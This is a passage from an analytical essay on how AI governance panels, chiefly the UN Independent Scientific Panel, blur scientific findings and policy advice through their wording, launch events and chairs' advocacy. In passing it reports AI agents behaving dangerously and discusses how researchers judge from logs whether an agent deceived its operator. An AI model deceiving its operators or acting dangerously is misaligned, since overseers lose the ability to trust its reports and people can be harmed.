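| "A balanced approach to AI governance would draw on a wide instrument spectrum" | 3.7 | Recommendation | "Balanced" praises the mix of laws and voluntary rules that the panel goes on to list |
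| For dialogue between developers, states and scientists, "more sustained processes are needed" | 3.7 | Recommendation | It tells governments to set something up |
| "A United Nations-based platform is also one promising option" | 3.7 | Recommendation, mildly put | It favours a venue without weighing its drawbacks |

Section 4 has the least policy advice of the three, since nearly all of it is about what researchers don't know and what the panel plans to do. The panel also says it "stands ready to take on new tasks as set by Member States". This offer is surprising because governments are not supposed to instruct the panel, though it isn't policy advice.

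The strongest policy wording is elsewhere in the report. The panel calls AI agents "a step change that demands action". On manipulation by chatbots, it writes that "legal incentives are needed for companies to develop safer systems". The chapter on democracy opens with the claim that "the most urgent governance shift required is from content moderation to system architecture". The panel describes something as needed, required, urgent or critical in at least a dozen sentences.

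"Requires" is a difficult word because it can appear in findings as well as recommendations, as in "training a frontier model requires thousands of chips". "Urgent" is a bigger problem because it means that waiting would have worse consequences than acting now, and nobody can compare those consequences without deciding what matters.

These recommendations point readers in one direction, although they are too general to commit anyone to much. None of them names a law, a threshold or an agency, and a government could supply "legal incentives" in many ways. This vagueness also lets the panel avoid comparing that direction with others.

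### Choosing the options and the frame

A panel can also steer readers by choosing which measures to mention. In the July report, the measures often involve the panel's own sponsor, the UN. The panel describes existing forums for dialogue as "thematic, partial and ad hoc" and then suggests one based at the UN. It writes that a Global Fund on AI, which the Secretary-General has proposed, "may help" with financing. In a box on open-source AI, it gives bodies like the UN "a critical role" in coordinating standards. It also says it starts "from the premise that the United Nations is the foremost global forum" on risks of this scale.

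The panel assumes all of this rather than establishing it as a finding, and it lists the weaknesses of the other venues without mentioning the UN's, such as how slowly rival states agree there. These claims may all be right, since no other forum includes nearly every country.

The panel is just as one-sided about a measure it dislikes. It objects that banning all access to generative AI for minors would conflict with useful applications in education and healthcare, and wouldn't protect adults. Both points are reasonable, but the panel doesn't discuss how much harm a ban might prevent, which a parliament considering one would also want to know.

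Framing is harder to spot because every sentence can be accurate. Both reports describe an "evidence dilemma" for governments. The 2026 International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) warns that acting too early may entrench measures that don't work, while waiting for conclusive data may leave society exposed. The UN Panel cites that report when it describes the dilemma, but its executive summary mentions only the danger that the evidence will come too late. Its governance section adds that governments acting now would have "insufficient scientific grounding", but not that they might entrench ineffective measures. Someone who reads only about the danger of delay will naturally conclude that governments should hurry.

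This was probably an accident. At the launch, Ressa said that policy fails both when it waits for evidence and when it acts without it.

In another example, the panel describes the differences between national AI laws as fragmentation and adds that "fragmentation is not fate". Someone who thinks countries learn by trying different rules would call the same differences an experiment.

### How the Safety Report words its rule

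Bengio and colleagues state that their report "does not make specific policy recommendations", and that neither the report nor its advisory panel endorses any particular regulatory approach. The word "specific" makes this rule easier to keep than the UN's ban on prescribing policy. For instance, the summary states that AI's risks "must be effectively managed" for people to get its full benefits. The Safety Report's rule clearly allows this statement because it doesn't tell anyone how to manage the risks.

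The narrower rule is more realistic for authors to follow, but it would also permit most of the UN Panel's recommendations, because statements such as "More sustained processes are needed" aren't specific.

The Safety Report has a different weakness because it includes forewords by two ministers. The British one mostly praises international cooperation, but in the other, the Indian minister Ashwini Vaishnaw writes that gaps in risk management "must be addressed alongside innovation" and that fair access to computing power and data is essential. His recommendations therefore appear at the front of a report that makes none of its own. The UN Panel's report has no such foreword, and the Safety Report's could easily go in a separate letter.

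### What the launch added

Guterres introduced the UN Panel's report to the press. In the official text, the United Nations' *Press Conference with the Co-Chairs of the Independent Scientific Panel* (2026), he draws "a single lesson" from the report, which is that governments and the public lose influence over where AI leads as it develops without common rules. He told governments, "Do not wait." He then left the room, "in full respect for the Panel's independence".

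Leaving was considerate, but the journalists already had their headline. As head of the UN, Guterres is entitled to urge governments to act, and nobody would expect him to be neutral about AI. The problem is that he presented his advice as the lesson of the report. The panel also found limited evidence on whether governance measures work, which a cautious minister could take as a reason to try rules on a small scale first. Guterres seems to have seen assessment and action as closely linked from the start. In March, he told the members that their work would help decision-makers move "from shared facts to workable solutions" (*Amid Rising Global Tensions, Secretary-General Urges Trusted Scientific Guidance on Artificial Intelligence*).

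The press release further mixed the panel's findings with officials' views. The United Nations (2026) printed Guterres's call to act "without delay" among quotations from the co-chairs. It also quoted Amandeep Gill, who coordinates the panel's secretariat, as saying that the realities in the report were "independently verified", although the panel had reviewed existing research rather than verified it. The release warns that safeguards "cannot keep pace" with AI, which implies that the gap cannot be closed. The panel wrote that evaluation methods and governance frameworks "are not keeping pace" and called the evidence dilemma "serious but not insurmountable".

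A few days later, UN News (2026) credited Ressa with a statement that the press release had attributed to Guterres, including the words "the cost of waiting is rising". She may have repeated his words, or an editor may have confused the two speakers. Either way, readers could no longer tell the sponsor's message from the panel's.

The co-chairs also went beyond the text by describing harm as under way where the report called it possible. The report's summary states that concentrated AI capabilities "could enable authoritarian capture", wording that forty members, including the co-chairs, had broadly agreed on. Media Rights Agenda's *UN Scientific Panel Warns AI Benefits Will Depend on Governance* quotes the co-chairs' joint message for the launch, in which they wrote that AI "is becoming a weapon and a tool of domination".

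At the press conference, the co-chairs repeatedly declined reporters' requests for recommendations. But when a reporter asked what would improve the evidence, Bengio replied, "you're asking for a recommendation", and then argued for more investment in independent research. Ressa listed better access for outside evaluators, common standards for reporting environmental effects, and more capacity for measurement outside the countries that build AI. These are sensible ideas, though researchers have an interest in calling for more research funding. The report's passage on regulating the machinery of persuasion, which Ressa called its "strongest directional claim", is also in effect a recommendation.

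She did handle one moment well, making clear that she was "speaking not as a panel chair" when she said that citizens could put pressure on governments that fail to act.

The press largely treated the report as advice. According to The National, the report urged governments to cooperate more and invest in technical expertise. The Stack wrote that the panel had avoided recommendations but called for "urgent and courageous regulation". The Indian Express ran the headline *Why the UN’s first scientific report on AI wants governments to act*, and UN News' *‘The science is here’* announced "evidence and options". Only Mila, the research institute Bengio founded, stressed that there were no recommendations. The report's wording and launch gave journalists grounds for reading it as advice, although journalists do simplify.

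### May a chair campaign?

Members' public statements outside the panel are the most awkward way for findings to drift into recommendations, because members serve in a personal capacity and keep their own opinions. On 23 September 2026, two days after the panel released its brief on the Hugging Face incident, Bengio said in *Professor Yoshua Bengio’s speech at the UN Security Council* that companies' AI agents had behaved in "unacceptably dangerous ways" and that the Council faced an "unprecedented threat". The summary on his website ends with "We must act now." He opened with the incidents rather than by saying whom he was speaking for, so a diplomat who had just read the brief could easily have taken the speech as the brief's conclusion.

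Both co-chairs had also supported specific policies before the General Assembly appointed them. In September 2025, they signed the Global Call for AI Red Lines, which urged governments to agree on international limits for AI by the end of 2026. A month later, Bengio signed a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence (AI that far surpasses people at nearly all mental tasks) until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely. Governments looking for that consensus would probably turn to the UN Panel, so Bengio would help judge whether the condition in the statement he signed had been met.

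Ressa has campaigned against disinformation for years. In April 2026, while the panel was working on its report, UN News (2026) reported her warning that AI was speeding up "narrative warfare" against democratic systems. The report's firmest policy wording is on that subject. She credited other members with the passage, and they may well have written it without her influence.

There is a good case for letting a chair speak out. A scientist who believes that a technology could kill a great many people has a duty to warn others, and taking an unpaid post shouldn't remove that duty. Bengio's views were well known when the members elected him, and readers can allow for a known opinion more easily than for a hidden one. A rule of silence would also drive away many of the best candidates. Bengio told the journalists that he and Ressa take part in policy debates as many climate scientists do, and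 that the panel is a separate exercise.

Journalists treat a chair's opinion as the panel's because the chair presents the report. They can do the same with a speech by an ordinary member, who is only one of forty. After Joëlle Barral and others called for calm in New York on 21 September, Deccan Chronicle reported in the headline of *Facts Over Fear* (2026) that the "UN AI Panel" had warned against apocalyptic rhetoric. Two days later, the panel's co-chair described an unprecedented threat, and anyone following the news would have struggled to work out what the panel thought.

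Rajendra Pachauri, who chaired the IPCC from 2002 to 2015, spoke publicly in favour of particular climate targets. The InterAcademy Council's 2010 review warned that straying into advocacy could only damage the IPCC's credibility, and recommended guidelines on who may speak for the panel.

A reasonable rule would let chairs describe dangers and urge governments to take them seriously, but not campaign for a particular measure on a subject their panel is assessing. At the start of every speech, they would have to state in what capacity they were speaking. Other members could campaign freely if they did the same. The rule should be stricter for the International AI Safety Report than for the UN Panel, because Bengio has the final say over the report's text.

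### Does advocacy cost trust?

Kotcher, Myers and colleagues (2017), in *Does Engagement in Advocacy Hurt the Credibility of Scientists?*, showed 1,235 American adults a short biography of a fictional climate scientist and one of six posts by him. The posts ranged from reporting a finding about carbon dioxide, through discussing the pros and cons of solutions and making a general call for action, to supporting a particular policy. People rated the scientist about equally credible in five of the six versions, including one in which he supported limits on emissions from coal-fired power stations. They rated him less credible only when he called for more nuclear power stations. Trust in climate scientists in general didn't differ between the groups.

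*Political Endorsement by Nature and Trust in Scientific Expertise during COVID-19* (Zhang, 2023) tested how the journal *Nature*'s endorsement of Joe Biden for president in 2020 affected trust in the journal and in scientists. In the summer of 2021, Zhang told some of 4,260 Americans about the endorsement and showed the others an unrelated announcement about the journal's design. Trump supporters who learned of the endorsement trusted *Nature* much less and scientists in general somewhat less. When offered articles about COVID-19, they requested the ones from *Nature* over a third less often than Trump supporters who saw the unrelated announcement. Biden supporters' trust hardly rose, and there was little sign that the endorsement changed anyone's opinion of the candidates.

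The results are fairly consistent. A scientist can call for action, and even for some policies, without losing much trust, but trust can fall a lot when the position divides people, especially if an institution takes it. The nuclear result also shows that it is hard to predict which policy will reduce trust.

Neither experiment closely resembles the situation of an AI panel. The participants were members of the public reacting to a single message, while a panel's main readers are officials who may follow it for years and have instructions from their governments. But Zhang's result deserves more weight for the UN Panel, because the panel needs governments that disagree with each other to accept the same text. If it lost one side's trust and gained none from the other, as *Nature* did, it could fail at this main task even if its average rating looked fine.

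### The honest broker

In *The Honest Broker* (2007), Roger Pielke Jr. describes four roles a scientist can take. A pure scientist publishes research and leaves others to use it. A science arbiter answers factual questions from decision-makers. An issue advocate narrows the choice by arguing for one option. An honest broker sets out the range of options and may widen it. Pielke objects to "stealth" advocacy, in which someone argues for a policy while claiming only to report the science, but not to open advocacy. He also thinks honest brokering usually takes a group with varied views, because one person will rarely do justice to every option.

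Under its mandate, the UN Panel looks most like an arbiter, since the resolution asks it to synthesise research and doesn't mention policy options. At the launch, Ressa said the panel gives "the evidence and the options", which is closer to the role of an honest broker. The July report is mostly an arbiter's work, with some options but few comparisons between them. Its sentences that use "needed" and "urgent" are mild cases of stealth advocacy, probably unintentional, though that won't matter to a government that dislikes them.

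### How much evidence is enough?

Philosophers have a deeper objection, that even an arbiter can't avoid value judgements. Richard Rudner points out in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953) that evidence never proves a hypothesis completely, so a scientist who accepts one has to decide that the evidence is strong enough. That decision should depend on how bad a mistake would be. People rightly want more evidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of a poison than that a batch of belt buckles is sound. Philosophers call this the argument from inductive risk.

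Suppose the evidence suggests a 30% chance that current AI models give amateurs substantial help in making a biological weapon, and a panel has to decide whether to state that they do. Let *F* be the harm from stating it if it's false, mainly through needless restrictions, and *M* the harm from leaving it out if it's true. Stating it does less expected harm if the probability is above *F* ÷ (*F* + *M*). A member who thinks a missed danger is nine times as bad as a false alarm would state it above 10%, while one who thinks a false alarm is nine times as bad as a missed danger would want more than 90%. At 30%, they disagree about whether to state it, even though they agree about all the evidence.

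Gregor Betz (2013), in *In Defence of the Value Free Ideal*, replies that the panel can write that the claim's probability is about 30%, which both members can sign, instead of stating the claim or leaving it out. Rudner had already objected that somebody still has to accept the 30%. Betz's solution is to hedge the sentence further, for example by giving a range or stating only that the evidence doesn't rule something out, until no informed person could reasonably doubt it. The UN Panel did this with biological weapons, writing that AI is lowering the expertise they require but that the actual extent of the risk is poorly understood.

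Hedging works, but it can remove a lot of useful information. If the only range that every member accepts runs from 1% to 90%, a panel that publishes it protects its neutrality but leaves the minister almost no better informed.

Heather Douglas (2000), in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science*, adds that researchers also make judgements of this kind earlier, when they collect and describe their data. Pathologists who examined the same slides of rat livers in studies of dioxin, a toxic chemical, disagreed about which showed tumours. AI researchers make a similar judgement when they read an agent's log and decide whether the agent deceived its operator or merely made a mistake. The published rate of deception depends on these decisions, and a panel can't remove their influence by hedging. But it can explain how the researchers counted and whether a stricter definition would change the result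 much.

This argument is sound, but it doesn't justify a panel recommending policies. Douglas herself holds that values may affect how much evidence a scientist demands, but must never replace evidence. Deciding that 30% is worth reporting is a much smaller judgement than deciding that a government should restrict a model.

### Mapping the routes

Ottmar Edenhofer, the IPCC co-chair who compared scientists to mapmakers, developed the idea with the philosopher Martin Kowarsch. In the model they set out in *Cartography of Pathways* (Edenhofer and Kowarsch, 2015), experts lay out several routes with the costs, side effects and uncertainties of each, the public and politicians debate them, and the experts revise the map. Edenhofer and Kowarsch reject a neat division in which politicians choose the aims and scientists find the means, because learning what the means involve can change people's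 minds about the aims. For example, a government might adopt a strict climate target and then learn that one way of meeting it would use so much farmland for fuel crops that food prices would rise. It might then choose another route or relax the target.

An AI panel could map policy options without recommending one. At the launch, an Al Jazeera reporter asked whether an international body should examine models before their release, and the co-chairs answered that they don't make recommendations. The panel could have compared such a body with national testing, voluntary testing by companies and no new rules, showing how long each might delay a release, who could do the tests and which dangers the tests would probably miss. Governments could then have chosen for themselves.

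A panel that maps policy routes has to choose which ones to include, and any it leaves out will look impossible. Mapping also takes more evidence than AI panels now have, so large parts of the map would be blank. But showing those gaps is better than calling a policy "needed" without the evidence, and researchers could see what to study next.

### Rules for drafting

Drafters should first state the aim, in the form "if the aim is X, then Y". This turns a hidden recommendation into a claim that evidence can test. They should also assess several options each time, including doing nothing new, which is what governments will do if they can't agree.

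Panel members should then ask whether two readers with opposite aims could both accept the sentence. A minister who wants rapid growth and one who wants strict safety rules can both accept that outside testing would delay a release by three months, but only the second can accept that the delay is worthwhile.

Authors are bad at applying this test to their own work, so a panel should make it one editor's only job. The editor would search the draft for words like "should", "must", "needed", "urgent" and "balanced", ask which aim each serves, and send the sentence back if there is no answer. She shouldn't work for the sponsor, and she would also need to read the press release and the chairs' launch message. This might take a week for a report of about 60 pages.

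The panel should agree on who speaks for it and what they may say. The sponsor can still comment, but in a separate statement, preferably on another day.

Here is what these rules would do to the UN Panel's sentence that the most urgent shift required is from content moderation to system architecture:

> If the aim is to reduce manipulation by AI, rules on how companies train and deploy their systems could address causes that removing individual posts does not. In one study, further training made models up to 51% more persuasive. Such rules would do less about small open models, which almost anyone can adapt to be as persuasive as the leading ones. Removing posts can limit the spread of known falsehoods, but only after publication. Without new rules, governments would avoid enforcement costs and the risk of restricting lawful speech, but would leave decisions about training and deployment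 to companies. There is little evidence on how well any of these options works.

The new version is much longer and unsuitable for a headline. But a free speech campaigner and a regulator could both accept it, and it includes a difficulty that the original obscures. The persuasiveness figure and the point about small open models both come from the panel's own chapter, where the point about small models is a serious limit on the policy the panel favours.

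### When neutrality goes too far

Some critics think panels are too timid about policy. The economist Richard Tol complains in *The IPCC and the Challenge of Ex Post Policy Evaluation* (2022) that the IPCC still concentrates on idealised future policies, although a large literature now examines what real climate policies have achieved. He doubts that the IPCC in its present form can switch to evaluating real policies. Its commitment to neutrality probably makes the switch harder, because evaluating a real policy means telling a particular government whether its policy worked.

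AI panels could easily go the same way. The UN Panel counted over 40 types of governance instrument and reported that few of them measure their own effects, but it hardly assessed whether any particular AI law had worked, though its mandate doesn't prevent this. "This law was meant to make companies report serious incidents, and they reported few of those that became public" would be a finding, even if an unwelcome one. The panel's planned brief on governance instruments will be a good test of whether it is willing to state such findings.

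A government that wants policy advice should ask for it openly. Britain's Climate Change Committee recommends limits on the country's emissions, and ministers who set a different limit have to explain why. The UN's earlier High-Level Advisory Body on AI could also make recommendations. Readers don't mistake such advice for a neutral assessment. If the General Assembly wanted policy advice on AI again, it should ask a separate group rather than let the UN Panel gradually take on that role. If the panel gave the advice itself, readers would suspect that it had chosen its findings to support its recommendations.

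The EU's panel shows that experts can prompt action without recommending any. Under Article 90 of the AI Act, its members can send the AI Office a "qualified alert" if they have reason to suspect that a general-purpose model poses a concrete, identifiable EU-wide risk, or that it meets the conditions for the Act's stricter rules on systemic risk. They must give the facts and their reasons. The Commission may then demand documents, evaluate the model and, if necessary, require the company to reduce the risk or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

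The experts therefore never have to decide what should happen to the company. The law also gives them some help with Rudner's problem by setting the standard of evidence. Europe's legislators chose a fairly low bar, "reason to suspect", presumably because they thought an unnecessary investigation was better than a missed danger. The General Assembly could do something similar for the UN Panel by deciding in advance how strong the evidence of a serious risk must be before the panel has to notify every government. The members would still have to judge whether the evidence met that standard, but governments would have made the value judgement.
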